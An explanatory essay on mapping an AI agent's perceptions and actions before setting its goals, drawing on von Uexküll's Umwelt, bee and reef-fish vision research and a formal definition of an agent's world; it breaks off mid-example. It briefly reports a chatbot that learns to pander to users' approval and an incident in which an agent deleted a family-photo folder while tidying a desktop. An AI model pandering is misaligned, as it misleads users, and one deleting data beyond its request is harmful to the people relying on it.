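# Mapping What an AI Agent Can Perceive and Affect Before Setting Its Goals

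## Why would a goal depend on what an agent can perceive and affect?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as a command line or a mail program, and reading what they return. People give the agent its goal in ordinary words, such as "fix this bug" or "book this trip." These instructions refer to the world as the person who wrote them knows it, but the agent has only the text and images that reach it and can change only what its tools can change. It may therefore follow the instructions and still produce a result that person did not want.

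A biologist who doesn't know what an animal can sense will eventually explain its behaviour by something the animal never noticed. Careful biologists therefore find out what a species can detect and do before they interpret its behaviour. One proposal is to follow the same order with AI agents, mapping what an agent can perceive and affect before writing its goal.

### The tick and its Umwelt

The biological idea comes from Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), an Estonian-German biologist who gave a technical meaning to *Umwelt*, the everyday German word for surroundings. An animal's Umwelt consists of its perceptual world, which is everything it perceives, and its effector world, which is everything it does. Von Uexküll gives this definition at the start of *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), a short book for general readers, and follows it directly with the example that made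 it famous, the female tick.

After mating, a female tick climbs to the tip of a twig and hangs there. She has no eyes, so she finds her way up using her light-sensitive skin. When a mammal passes below, she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. If it is cold, she has missed the mammal and has to climb again.

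The tick responds to a few cues and never needs to recognise a mammal. A cue is an observable feature that usually, but not always, accompanies what matters. Experimenters who offered ticks other fluids behind artificial membranes found that a tick will drink any liquid of the right temperature. Relying on temperature does her no harm in the woods, where a warm liquid under skin is blood. The meal is her last, and afterwards she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

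The tick's perceptions and actions affect each other. The smell makes her drop, she lands on warm skin, and the warmth makes her search for a bare patch. Uexküll called this the function-circle. An animal picks out certain stimuli and responds to them, its responses change the outer world, and those changes alter the stimuli. Researchers in embodied cognition, who study how the body and its surroundings together control behaviour, now use the term sensorimotor loop. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2016) treats the loop and the function-circle as the same thing and derives from it a mathematical definition of an agent's Umwelt.

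Uexküll also drew a rule for research from this. In a newer translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he says the first task is to identify the animal's perception signs and construct its environment from them. He adds that the surroundings in which we see the animal are only our own, human environment. A human observer's list of what is in the meadow therefore reflects human perception.

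In *How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt*, Bueno-Guerra (2018) reminds experimenters to establish what a species perceives, and which actions it can take, before they design a test. She recalls a cartoon in which an examiner tells a monkey, a fish, an elephant and other animals that, to be fair, they must all take the same exam and climb a tree.

Two things about the word need saying before it goes anywhere near software. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt*, points out that Uexküll used it in two senses: for the features of an environment that an animal can detect and use, which an outsider can study, and for the animal's private experience, which nobody else can reach. Only the sense that an outsider can study is needed for AI agents, and it leaves open whether they experience anything. The other point is that Uexküll would probably have disliked the whole exercise. He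 insisted that animals are subjects and not machines, and he wrote against colleagues who thought otherwise. (He also modelled the state on an organism and welcomed the Nazi seizure of power as the realisation of that idea. Feiten's view is that anyone who rejects the comparison of states with organisms can use the biology without the politics.)

### One turn of an agent's loop

A tool-using agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes text and images to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent that runs on the user's computer.

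The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model generates either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn may take hundreds of these rounds, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call.

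The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models never receive the code behind a developer's tool. They receive a schema, which describes the tool and its inputs, and later the result of any call. Two tools named "archive" with the same description would therefore look the same to the model, even if one stored files permanently and the other erased them after thirty days.

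This is recognisably Uexküll's circle, because a request changes something, the result enters the prompt, and the prompt shapes the next request. Neither Bolin nor Anthropic draws the comparison, so it is an inference, though a short one. The comparison is limited because the tick on her twig has little more than a few responses, while a language model draws on a vast store of text about folders, offices and colleagues. From that text it can infer that somebody may still need an old file, but not which file or who needs it.

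*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which developers train and test language-model agents, defines the state as the full condition of the environment at a given moment. The observation space is everything the agent can receive as input. The action space is everything it can do, although what the agent can actually bring about may differ from what its designers wrote down. The agent never receives the state itself and chooses each action based on its history, which is what it has received and done so far.

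Hidden state is any part of the state that the observations do not reveal. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent deletes a file called report.txt, but the command may return nothing informative, so the text the model sees may look much as it would if the file were still there. The change shows up only later, when the agent tries to open the file and gets an error.

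### Tidying the shared folder

Suppose a small office tells an agent to tidy the shared folder. The agent can list the files, read them, see when somebody last changed them, and move, rename or delete them. It cannot see who still needs a file.

Suppose that on one Monday a colleague in another town needs last year's budget for a meeting, and on another Monday nobody needs it. The file has the same name, date and contents both times, so everything that reaches the agent is the same. An agent chooses its actions from its history alone, so it will treat the budget the same way on both days, or with the same odds if its choices are partly random. "Delete whatever nobody needs" is a clear instruction to a person who can ask around, but this agent can't carry it out, however capable the model is, because it can't tell the two Mondays apart.

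The agent can fall back on a cue instead. Most files that nobody has touched for a year are no longer needed, so it deletes them all, including the budget, which someone still needs.

If the agent also had a tool for sending messages, it could find out whether a file is needed by asking the colleagues and waiting for their answers. "Delete what nobody needs, after asking" would then be a workable goal. If the agent cannot send messages but can move files to an archive, the better goal is to move old files there and delete nothing, because after a wrong guess a colleague only has to spend a minute searching. If deletion is permanent, the instruction ought to rule it out. The aim is the same in each case, an orderly folder and no harm done, but the right wording depends on what the agent can perceive and affect.

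The instruction to tidy the folder is a case of goal misspecification, in which an outcome can satisfy the stated goal, or earn the stated reward, even though the person who set it did not want that outcome. An empty folder, for example, counts as tidy. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, identifies the danger as systems that optimise rigidly for the literal specification and miss what the user meant. Its example is a chatbot that developers train to say things users approve of, and that learns to pander to their opinions, responding to approval as the tick responds to warmth.

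In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, he alleged that it deleted a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs, which he later recovered with help from Apple's support staff. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that its script had removed "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The story relies on Davidov's account, and an agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what went wrong. But if it is roughly right, the main problem was that the agent was mistaken about what the folder contained, rather than how the goal was worded, since Davidov had asked it to delete temporary files and not photographs. The agent could presumably have listed the folder's contents first.

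Still, a user who had first written down that this agent could erase a whole folder with one command might have worded the request differently or withheld that command from the agent. The product doesn't require users to consider this. Anthropic's guide to sorting files with Cowork lists rules for what to keep, archive or delete under "optional context".

An agent can also tidy a folder badly when it can read every file, because it may sort by file type while the person thinks of the folder as pieces of work. For example, a report might consist of a text, the spreadsheet behind it and four charts that the text links to. The person who wrote the report sees these files as one thing, but the agent puts the text under documents and the charts under pictures, which breaks the links.

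An agent's ontology here means the set of things and properties into which its model divides the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between that ontology and the human one in which somebody has expressed a goal. Learning from human writing and using human words surely helps language models avoid mismatches, but it may not prevent them all. *Alignment Games* (2026), a framework for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI systems, starts from the observation that collaborators can interpret the concepts behind their joint work differently while their shared language hides the difference. For example, a person may ask for a "report" and expect charts, and neither side notices the misunderstanding until the agent delivers a report without charts.

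Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, connected this problem with Uexküll in *The AI is the model*, an essay on how AI systems might learn what people want (value learning). He calls the world-model with which an AI best predicts events its "native ontology". Suppose this model describes the world in terms of atoms, and Steiner wants to go to the gym. No arrangement of atoms is the thing he wants, because "gym" and "go" belong to a coarser description of the world, which also includes a person called Charlie who has wishes. To represent the wish, the AI needs that whole description, so it has to model Steiner's entire Umwelt.

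Steiner wants to map the human's Umwelt so that the machine can understand the goal, while the proposal to map before specifying starts with the machine's. The office folder needs both maps, because the mistake with the charts shows up only when someone compares how the agent divides the folder with how the author does. Steiner also doubts that human values can be separated from the model and given to a planner, because they make sense only together with the rest of the model. If he is right, the meaning of a written goal always depends on the system reading it, which is a reason to study that system first and not to expect too much of the wording.

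### Map first, specify second

The proposal has no single founding text or established field under its name. It combines work done for other purposes. Separately from Steiner's work, *Situating AI Agents in their World* (Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa, 2025) applied the Umwelt idea to agent design, using a system in which each agent perceives and affects only a limited aspect of a shared environment. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the study of neural representations, and argues that artificial networks can also have an Umwelt, determined by their architecture, training data and learning objectives. The rule for writing goals is an inference from these works.

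Deciding what to map seems to require a goal already. Even a small folder has more features than anyone could list, from the length of the file names to the typeface of the third report, and most of them do not matter. Uexküll could select features by their biological significance to the animal, which is why butyric acid belongs to the tick's Umwelt. A software agent gets its purpose from the person who is about to write the instruction, so the map cannot strictly come first. A rough wish has to precede it, such as an orderly folder and no colleague left without a file. The map then covers what matters to that wish, such as whether the agent can find out who needs a file and whether anyone can undo a deletion. The person words the goal exactly only after somebody has checked these points.

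## How do biologists work out what an animal can perceive and do?

Biologists have studied what animals can perceive for more than a century, even though animals cannot describe what they see. They find out which receptors an animal has and what reaches those receptors in its habitat, then predict which stimuli the animal can tell apart. They test the prediction against the animal's behaviour. To design a fair test, they also need to know what the animal does spontaneously and how it interacts with its own species. Few studies include every step, and some follow a different order. Biologists have developed this method furthest for colour vision, especially in honeybees.

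### Counting the receptors

A photoreceptor is a cell that responds to light. It absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but its response depends only on how much light it absorbs. A moderate light at the cell's best wavelength can therefore produce the same response as a strong light at the edge of its range. *Perception Space* (Chittka and Brockmann, 2005) explains that a single receptor cannot separate wavelength from intensity. To see colour, an animal needs at least two types of receptor, and neurons that subtract one type's signal from another's.

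Honeybees have three types of colour receptor. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) gives their peak sensitivities as 344 nanometres (ultraviolet), 436 (blue) and 544 (green). People also have three types, but theirs are blue, green and red. A bee can therefore see ultraviolet markings on a petal that are invisible to a person, but it sees little of what people call red. A list of an animal's receptors also shows which differences it cannot see. Orange light of 590 nanometres mixed with blue light of 440 looks the same to a bee as pure blue-green light of 490, because both affect its three receptor types in the same way.

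Biologists can't work out an animal's colour vision just by counting its genes for opsins, the proteins that make photoreceptors sensitive to light. Some dragonflies have up to 40 of these genes, but this doesn't give them 40-fold colour vision. *High diversity of arthropod colour vision* (Yilmaz, Hempel de Ibarra and Kelber, 2022) gives several reasons why a gene count overstates what an animal sees. An insect may use one opsin as a larva and another as an adult, have different opsins in the upper and lower halves of its eye, or produce two in the same cell. Opsins help with colour only if they are in different receptors that view the same part of the scene at the same time. Counting pigments can also give too low a number. One jumping spider has only two visual pigments, but a red filter in front of some of its green receptors gives it a third receptor type.

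Even a complete list of an animal's working receptors does not show how the animal uses them. The swallowtail butterfly *Papilio xuthus* has eight kinds of receptor, but it relies on a four-receptor mechanism when it looks for food (Clark, Santer and Brebner, 2017, *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*).

### What reaches the receptors

The light that enters an eye from a leaf or a fish depends on the illumination as well as on the surface. Water absorbs some wavelengths more than others, so the same fish sends different light to an onlooker at different depths. Researchers therefore measure the spectrum of the light and the reflectance of the object, and calculate how much light each receptor type would catch:

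q = ∫ S(λ) I_stimulus(λ) dλ / ∫ S(λ) I_background(λ) dλ

Here S(λ) is the receptor's sensitivity at wavelength λ, and the two I terms are the light that reaches the eye from the object and from its background. Dividing by the background accounts for adaptation, since a receptor that has been facing bright green foliage responds less to green.

A laboratory can remove signals that matter to an animal or add ones that nobody intended. Many fish use ultraviolet colours in courtship, but Schweinfurth and Frommen point out in *Beyond the null* (2025) that researchers, who cannot see ultraviolet, tend to leave it out of their designs. A fish might then seem to ignore a mate's appearance because the relevant part of it is missing. Computer screens can add unintended signals. A standard monitor refreshes 60 times a second, which people do not notice, but honeybees can detect flicker up to about 200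 times a second. In *Through an animal's eye* (2024), Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues give this as one of several reasons for caution with screens, some of which also emit heat or polarised light that many insects can sense.

Sometimes biologists notice a behaviour first and then look for the signal that guides it. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch discovered that a honeybee returning from a good source of food dances to tell other bees where the food is. Part of the dance is a straight run, and on a horizontal surface the bee makes this run at the same angle to the sun as her flight to the food. His Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (von Frisch, 1973), describes a puzzle. He had put a roof over his hive to keep it cool, so the dancers could not see the sun, yet they usually pointed the right way. They lost their direction only when clouds covered the patch of sky they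 could see.

Light from a blue sky is polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and this direction varies across the sky with the position of the sun. To find out whether bees used this pattern, von Frisch placed a polarising sheet between the dancing bees and the sky. When he turned the sheet, the dances turned by a corresponding angle. Bees can therefore detect a pattern in a sky that looks plain blue to people, and a list of signals based on human eyesight would have omitted it.

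### Predicting which colours differ

Once researchers know how much light each type of receptor absorbs, they can predict whether an animal can tell two colours apart. Most use the receptor-noise-limited model, which Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio published in 1998. It assumes that the animal judges colour only by comparing signals from different receptor types, that changes in brightness alone don't affect this comparison, and that random variation in the receptors limits which colours the animal can distinguish.

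Take an animal with two receptor types looking at two colours. Let Δf1 be the difference between the first receptor's responses to the two colours, and Δf2 the same for the second receptor. If one colour is simply a brighter version of the other, both responses rise by the same amount and Δf1 − Δf2 is zero. If the colours differ in more than brightness, some difference remains. The receptors are noisy, however, and their responses vary with standard deviations e1 and e2 even when the light is constant. Since the two sources of noise are independent, their variances add, and the comparison has a standard deviation of √(e1² + e2²). The model divides the signal by this noise:

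ΔS = |Δf1 − Δf2| / √(e1² + e2²)

Suppose Δf1 = 0.10 and Δf2 = 0.02. If f is the logarithm of the catch, the second colour gives the first receptor about 10 per cent more light and the second receptor about 2 per cent more. Let both noise values be 0.05. The numerator is 0.08 and the denominator is √0.005, or about 0.071, so ΔS is about 1.13. This is just above the nominal threshold of 1, where the signal equals one standard deviation of the noise, so the animal should just be able to tell the colours apart.

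If both noise values were 0.10, ΔS would fall to about 0.57 and the animal should fail to tell the same colours apart. The prediction therefore depends on an accurate noise estimate, and for many species nobody has measured the noise.

Vorobyev and Osorio gave separate equations for two, three and four receptor types. Clark and colleagues derived a single one for any number:

(ΔS)² = [ Σ (Δfi − Δfj)² / (ei² ej²) ] / [ Σ 1/ek² ]

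The upper sum runs over every pair of receptor types, and the lower sum runs over each individual type. With two types, the expression reduces to the formula above.

### Putting the model to the test on a reef fish

The model is good at predicting how animals as different as butterflies, lizards and birds detect faint colours against grey. Biologists also use it far outside those conditions, for example to judge whether a brightly coloured animal is camouflaged from its predators. Green, Guevara and colleagues (2022) tested it over a much wider range of colours in *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish*.

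The researchers tested the triggerfish *Rhinecanthus aculeatus*, which has three receptor types. Each fish swam up to a sheet of printed dots like the plates used to test people for colour blindness. One dot differed in colour from the rest and had a piece of squid hidden beneath it. The fish succeeded if it pecked that dot within 30 seconds. The other dots varied in brightness, so the fish could not find the odd one by looking for the lightest or darkest. To check that the fish were not smelling the squid, the researchers also ran trials with the food under a randomly chosen ordinary dot, and the fish found it in only 3 of 48 trials.

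The researchers varied how far the odd dot's colour lay from that of the others and estimated the threshold, the distance at which a fish would succeed half the time. They tested four background colours, in four directions from each, such as towards a stronger green or towards blue. They added five directions around grey from an earlier study, for a total of 21 directions. According to the model, every threshold should be 1.

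| Colour of the other dots | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Weak green | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Weak teal | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Strong green | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Strong blue | 1.3 | above 4.6 |

In 20 of the 21 directions, the fish needed a larger difference than the model predicted. They did worst when the odd dot was a more saturated (further from grey) version of an already saturated colour. In one direction from strong blue, no fish reached the halfway mark with any colour the researchers' printer could produce. The fish were usually better at noticing a change of hue, such as from green towards blue, than a change of saturation, but around weak teal they were better at noticing a change of saturation.

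A poor noise estimate could have caused some of this, because nobody had measured receptor noise in the species. Green and colleagues had assumed a conventional value and adjusted it for the number of cells of each type. The thresholds still ranged from 0.41 to 2.92 when they doubled the estimate, and from 0.80 to 3.03 when they raised it only for the short-wavelength receptor. Either change brought the average closer to 1, but the thresholds still varied with colour and direction, so the researchers looked for the cause in later processing. Neurons may compress strong signals, for example, or the fish may sort colours into categories, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

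The result limits what anyone can infer from receptors alone. An animal cannot tell two stimuli apart if they have exactly the same effect on all of its receptors. It may also fail to tell them apart when the effects differ, because later processing can discard the difference or the task may not prompt the animal to use it. Only a behavioural test can show whether the animal distinguishes them, and the finding applies only to the colours and task tested.

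### Von Frisch's grey cards

The uneven brightness of the triggerfish's dots deals with a problem that earlier bee researchers had not solved. In the nineteenth century, John Lubbock trained bees to return to a coloured card by putting honey on it. This did not prove that they saw its colour, since a colour-blind bee could have recognised the card by its brightness.

Charles Henry Turner, a zoologist whom American universities refused to employ because he was black, tried again in 1910 while working as a schoolteacher. He baited red cardboard discs, cones and boxes with honey, and bees learned to visit them. Giurfa, Giurfa de Brito and colleagues explain in *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees* (2021) that bees probably could not see his red as a colour, and that the smell of the honey also influenced their choices. So Turner had probably tested whether bees could find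 a dark object, with some help from its smell.

Von Frisch published his solution in 1914. He fed bees sugar water on a blue card that lay among grey cards ranging from white to black. He reasoned that if bees went by brightness alone, one of the greys would look the same to them as the blue, and they would confuse the two. The greys had to be close enough in shade for one to match, so von Frisch began with 30 shades before reducing them to 15. For the test, he laid out new cards in a new arrangement and offered no sugar (Menzel and Daumer, 2025, *Karl von Frisch*). The bees could not follow the smell of food, scent left by earlier visitors or their memory of the place, but they still landed only on the blue card.

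When he trained bees on red, they confused it with black. That failure makes the success with blue more convincing, because the procedure could produce a negative result.

Many biologists at the time thought that insects were completely colour-blind. Carl von Hess, the leading advocate of this view, had studied which lights animals move towards without training. His method measured an inborn reaction to light, but an animal may see a difference that doesn't affect this reaction. Von Frisch instead gave his bees a reason to use the difference. Researchers still use his design. *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee, Apis dorsata* (2023) describes separate tests in which bees had to find a colour among greys and among other colours.

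### When the researcher's own senses mislead

Biologists now expect some animals to sense things that people cannot. In *Von Uexküll Revisited*, Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen (2019) argue that biologists are worse at noticing when an animal misses something that people find obvious. The paper describes three human biases. Researchers assume without testing that an animal perceives a stimulus as people perceive or measure it. They attach too much importance to whatever looks complex or striking to them. They also assume that animals divide the sensory world the way scientists do.

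An animal's appearance can mislead people about what it can see. Caves, Frank and Johnsen (2016) measured the eyesight of cleaner shrimp, which pick parasites off reef fish. They concluded that the shrimp can make out the outlines of large objects but not the colour patterns of other shrimp, even close up. This counts against the idea that the shrimp use their bright, intricate patterns to recognise one another, as their appearance might suggest. If the patterns are signals at all, they may be meant for the fish, many of which have good colour vision and sharper sight.

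Scientists usually describe a colour by separate measures such as hue and brightness, but Johnsen and Caves warn in *How our perceptual and cognitive biases may influence our study* that animals may not divide colour this way. It is also uncertain whether animals sort colours into categories like "blue" and "green". In a classic experiment, pigeons matched colours to samples and switched from one sample to another at much the same hues, even after the researchers changed the training colours, suggesting that pigeons have colour categories of their own. But according to *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026), a more recent experiment found no shared categories among monkeys, so the question remains open.

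Researchers can also know a fact about an animal's senses and still forget it when designing an experiment. Experimenters often train bees by rewarding a correct choice with a drop of sugar water and punishing a wrong one with a drop of bitter quinine solution. Both drops look like water to people, but quinine solution absorbs ultraviolet light, which bees can see. A bee may therefore be able to recognise the quinine by its colour and avoid it without learning what the experiment was supposed to teach.

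Brebner and colleagues reviewed 22 papers, published between January 2019 and August 2023, on experiments that used quinine in visual learning tasks with bees. None mentioned the problem. In four of the experiments, the drops were inside tubes or drilled holes, where the bees most likely could not see them. Two papers gave enough detail about the lighting and background to work out what the bees could have seen. The other 16 did not give enough detail to tell whether the bees could see the drops.

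The results may still be right. In two earlier control experiments, bees did not learn to avoid a target marked only by a drop of quinine, although the background may have hidden the drop's colour. Visible drops could also make bees seem less capable than they are. If the drops were visible in training but absent from the test, a bee might take the change as a sign that there was no food and stop trying. Brebner and colleagues recommend a control for quinine in each experiment, because whether bees can see the drop depends on the lamp and the surface under it. Winder (2025), in *Known and Unknown Biases*, calls biases that researchers know to exist but overlook "unknown knowns".

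### Asking in a way the animal can answer

A test of perception also needs a response from the animal. Because people tend to think of human responses, such as pointing, biologists first watch the animal and draw up an ethogram, a catalogue of the actions its species performs. Bueno-Guerra recommends choosing the response from this catalogue. Tortoises cannot point, but researchers have let them choose between two pictures by pushing a touch screen with their noses. Dogs have chosen between photographs of human faces in the same way. To test whether honeybees avoid a choice when they are unsure, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron put the two options in separate chambers and let the bees fly into either.

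Bueno-Guerra argues that when comparing species, the actions need not look alike as long as they serve the same function. For example, a tortoise's nudge and a bee's flight can both express a choice.

The sense a test relies on matters as much as the action it requires. In the mirror test, experimenters judge whether an animal recognises itself by how it responds to its reflection. New Caledonian crows, which do well on other tests of intelligence, have failed it. Many animals identify each other mainly by smell, and some researchers have suggested that dogs might pass a version of the test based on scent. The time of day can matter too. Rats and mice are active at night, but experimenters tested them in the light for most of a century.

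Bueno-Guerra adds a social world, which covers how members of a species usually treat each other, to von Uexküll's perceptual and effector worlds. Experiments with chimpanzees show why this addition matters. For years, researchers tested whether chimpanzees can work out what others know, mostly with cooperative tasks, and concluded that they cannot. Then Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food, and the animals took account of what their rivals knew. Schweinfurth and Frommen consider the earlier conclusion a false negative. They suspect that researchers were slow to discover the error because people often use this ability to cooperate.

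Social assumptions can also distort how researchers interpret a positive result. In a study that was still unpublished when she described it, Bueno-Guerra and her colleagues let chimpanzees watch one person hit somebody and another stop the fight and comfort the victim. The chimpanzees then chose between the two people. As a group they had no clear preference, but young males consistently chose the attacker. Bueno-Guerra suggests that an adolescent male may have seen the attacker as a strong ally for future fights. Her data do not prove this explanation, but they show how much an observer would be relying on human morality if they concluded that the young males liked bad behaviour.

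### Reading the result

An animal can sense something without using it for the purpose a biologist expects. Von Frisch and his co-worker Martin Lindauer noticed that at certain hours dancing bees pointed well to the left or right of the food. The size of the error changed over the day, but it followed the same curve each time under the same conditions. The errors disappeared when Lindauer and his student H. Martin screened out the earth's magnetic field, which showed that bees are sensitive to magnetism. But in 1973 von Frisch knew of no evidence that bees use this sense to find their way across country, as people do with a compass.

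An animal's failure to respond is just as easy to misread. The ear specialist Otto Körner was so sure that fish are deaf that he had an opera singer perform for a catfish. The fish took no notice, but only because singing meant nothing to it. Von Frisch got a catfish of his own and whistled each time before he fed it. Menzel and Daumer report that when Körner came to watch, von Frisch whistled softly from a corner of the room and the fish came out of its tube to look for food.

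A test must rule out clues the experimenter did not intend. The American biologist Adrian Wenner accepted that the bees' dance contains directions but argued that other bees ignore them and find the food by smell. In reply, von Frisch laid his hive on its side and hid the sky, so the dancers had neither gravity nor light to guide them and danced in all directions. Their followers flew out to scented plates on every side. He then set the hive upright and left the plates where they were. Within minutes, newly alerted bees were flying towards the food, and soon none came to the plates in the other three directions. The scents had not changed, so smell could not explain the difference.

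An animal that fails a test may have perceived everything but been unable to do what the experimenter required. To check for this, Schweinfurth and Frommen recommend a positive control, such as an easier version of the task that shows whether the animal understood it. The dwarf honeybee of India, *Apis florea*, builds its comb in the open and dances on the flat top, where it can orient its run directly by the sun. When Lindauer forced these bees onto the vertical side of the comb, their dances no longer indicated any direction, because they cannot convert an angle to the sun into an angle to the vertical as European honeybees do. If he had tested them only there, he could have concluded that the species cannot signal direction.

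## Can an agent's world be defined exactly?

Each behavioural experiment tests one distinction. Von Frisch showed that bees can tell blue from grey, but every other pair of colours needed its own test, and no number of tests would have listed everything a bee can tell apart. A definition can cover everything if someone first specifies which states the world can be in, how the agent's actions change them and how its sensors respond. Ay and Löhr start from such a description and derive every difference the agent could detect. They use measure theory, the mathematics behind probability, but ordinary lists are enough when the number of states is finite.

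### The loop in four parts

Ay and Löhr divide the sensorimotor loop into world, sensors, memory and actuators. At each step, the sensors read the world, the reading changes the memory, the agent chooses an action based on its memory, and the action helps determine the world's next state. Any of these steps can be random. For example, the rule for the sensors gives the probability of each possible reading in each state of the world. For a tool-using agent, the readings are the text and images that the harness adds to the prompt, the memory is the prompt so far, and the actions are tool calls.

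Researchers usually describe language-model agents with a close relative of this loop, the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Li and colleagues call an environment fully observable if the observation and the state are identical, as in a game that describes its full status in text at every step. Their examples of partial observability include WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents, where the agent sees only the tab in focus or the part of the page in view. The reward can be hidden too. In the model behind *NeSyFS* (2026), a planning method for language-model agents, the reward depends on the final state and marks whether the task succeeded, but the agent observes neither the reward nor the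 state while it works.

Partial observability covers both temporarily and permanently hidden things. An agent can see the bottom of a web page by scrolling down, but it may have no way to find out whether a colleague in another town needs last year's budget. Ay and Löhr's definition separates the two cases.

### States that no action can tell apart

Take two states of the world, w and w′. Let the agent start in w and carry out some fixed sequence of actions, and work out how probable each possible series of sensor readings is. Then do the same from w′. If the probabilities agree for every sequence of actions, Ay and Löhr call the two states sensorily equivalent:

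w ~ w′ if P(s₁, s₂, … | w, a₁, a₂, …) = P(s₁, s₂, … | w′, a₁, a₂, …) for every sequence a₁, a₂, …

Here the a's are actions and the s's are readings. Changing its plan as readings come in does not help an agent, because at every step it still follows one of these sequences, and the probabilities match along all of them.

Equivalent states form a class. A set of states is a distinction if knowing the class of the world's current state is enough to tell whether that state is in the set. Every distinction is therefore one or more classes joined together, except the empty set, which contains none. An agent with n classes has 2ⁿ distinctions, counting the empty set and the set of all states. An agent that can make a distinction can also make its opposite, and it can join two distinctions with "or". Mathematicians call a collection of sets with these properties a σ-algebra, and Ay and Löhr propose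 this one as the formal meaning of an agent's Umwelt.

The definition sets an upper limit on what an agent might detect. If one sensor responds to heat and another to smoke, it follows that the agent could detect the two together, but Ay and Löhr point out that no part of the agent need ever combine them. The definition also puts two states in the same class only if they give exactly the same probabilities for sensor readings. If a sensor reads 1 with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.501 in another, the states fall into different classes, even though the gap would be only twice the standard error after a million readings.

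A trained model may use fewer distinctions than its inputs allow, much as the triggerfish missed differences between colours that its receptors should have picked up. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if the next word fragment has the same probabilities in both, whatever text comes before it, though a camera might still detect a difference. Dalla Riva proves that a model reaches the lowest possible prediction error only if it distinguishes all the states that its training texts distinguish. Distinctions that matter only in later use do not reduce that error, and pressure towards simpler representations tends to remove the distinctions that improve prediction least. The proof concerns an ideal optimum, and Dalla Riva's experiments used very small models and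 translations of three books.

### A world of coin flips

Ay and Löhr illustrate the definition with a world of five states and an agent that can only watch. Its sensor reads 0 or 1.

| State | Sensor reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

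If the world starts in state 4 or state 5, it stays there, and the readings look like endless flips of a fair coin. If it starts in state 2, the first reading is certain to be 0, and the rest look like coin flips. State 3 works the same way, except that the first reading is certain to be 1. A single 0 wouldn't prove that the world had started in state 2, but state 2 has a class of its own because the probabilities of its readings differ from those of the other states.

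If the world starts in state 1, the first reading is a fair coin flip. The world then moves to state 2 or state 3 at random, so the second reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1. From the third reading onwards, the world is in state 4. The agent therefore receives only fair coin flips, as it does from states 4 and 5, so its classes are {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}.

An outside observer who knows how the world moves between states has a reason to separate state 1 from state 4, because state 1 leads to states that the sensor can tell apart and state 4 leads only to itself. Ay and Löhr also define this outside view. They first group the states that the sensors cannot immediately tell apart, then split groups where necessary to predict which group the world will enter next, and repeat until no more splits are needed. Here the result is {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}. They prove that the outside view contains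 every distinction in the agent's own view, and the example shows that it can contain more.

The agent has no way of noticing the loss. Ay and Löhr prove that, under some technical conditions, the world can always be given different rules that use only the agent's own distinctions and produce exactly the same readings. The agent in the example could believe that states 1, 4 and 5 are a single state that never changes. It would be wrong, but all its predictions would be as good as those of someone who knew the truth. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that an agent is right about what it cannot sense.

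### Watching without acting, acting without watching

Von Uexküll wrote that the perceptual world and the effector world together form a closed unit, but he gave no rule for combining them. One could keep only the distinctions that belong to both worlds, or all those that belong to either. Ay and Löhr compare these options with their own definition by applying all three to two extreme agents, a passive observer that has sensors but cannot act and a blind actor that can act but has no sensors.

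| Agent | Distinctions in both worlds | Distinctions in either world | Ay and Löhr's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observer | none | its perceptual world | at least its perceptual world |
| Blind actor | none | its effector world | none |

If an agent's Umwelt included only what it can both perceive and affect, a passive observer would have none, although it can tell some states apart. Including everything the agent can either perceive or affect would credit a blind actor with differences that only others can detect. Ay and Löhr's definition starts with perception and counts actions to the extent that they help the agent perceive more. For example, scrolling enlarges a web agent's world because it brings new text into view. A passive observer's world may also extend beyond what it perceives at one moment, because a series of readings can reveal what a single reading does not.

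### Eight states of a repair job

Suppose a programming agent has been working on a bug, and three facts about the result matter: whether the existing tests pass, whether the bug is fixed, and whether the program is connected to the live database or a copy. That makes eight possible states. Suppose also that the existing tests never run the buggy code, always give the same result in the same state, and change nothing.

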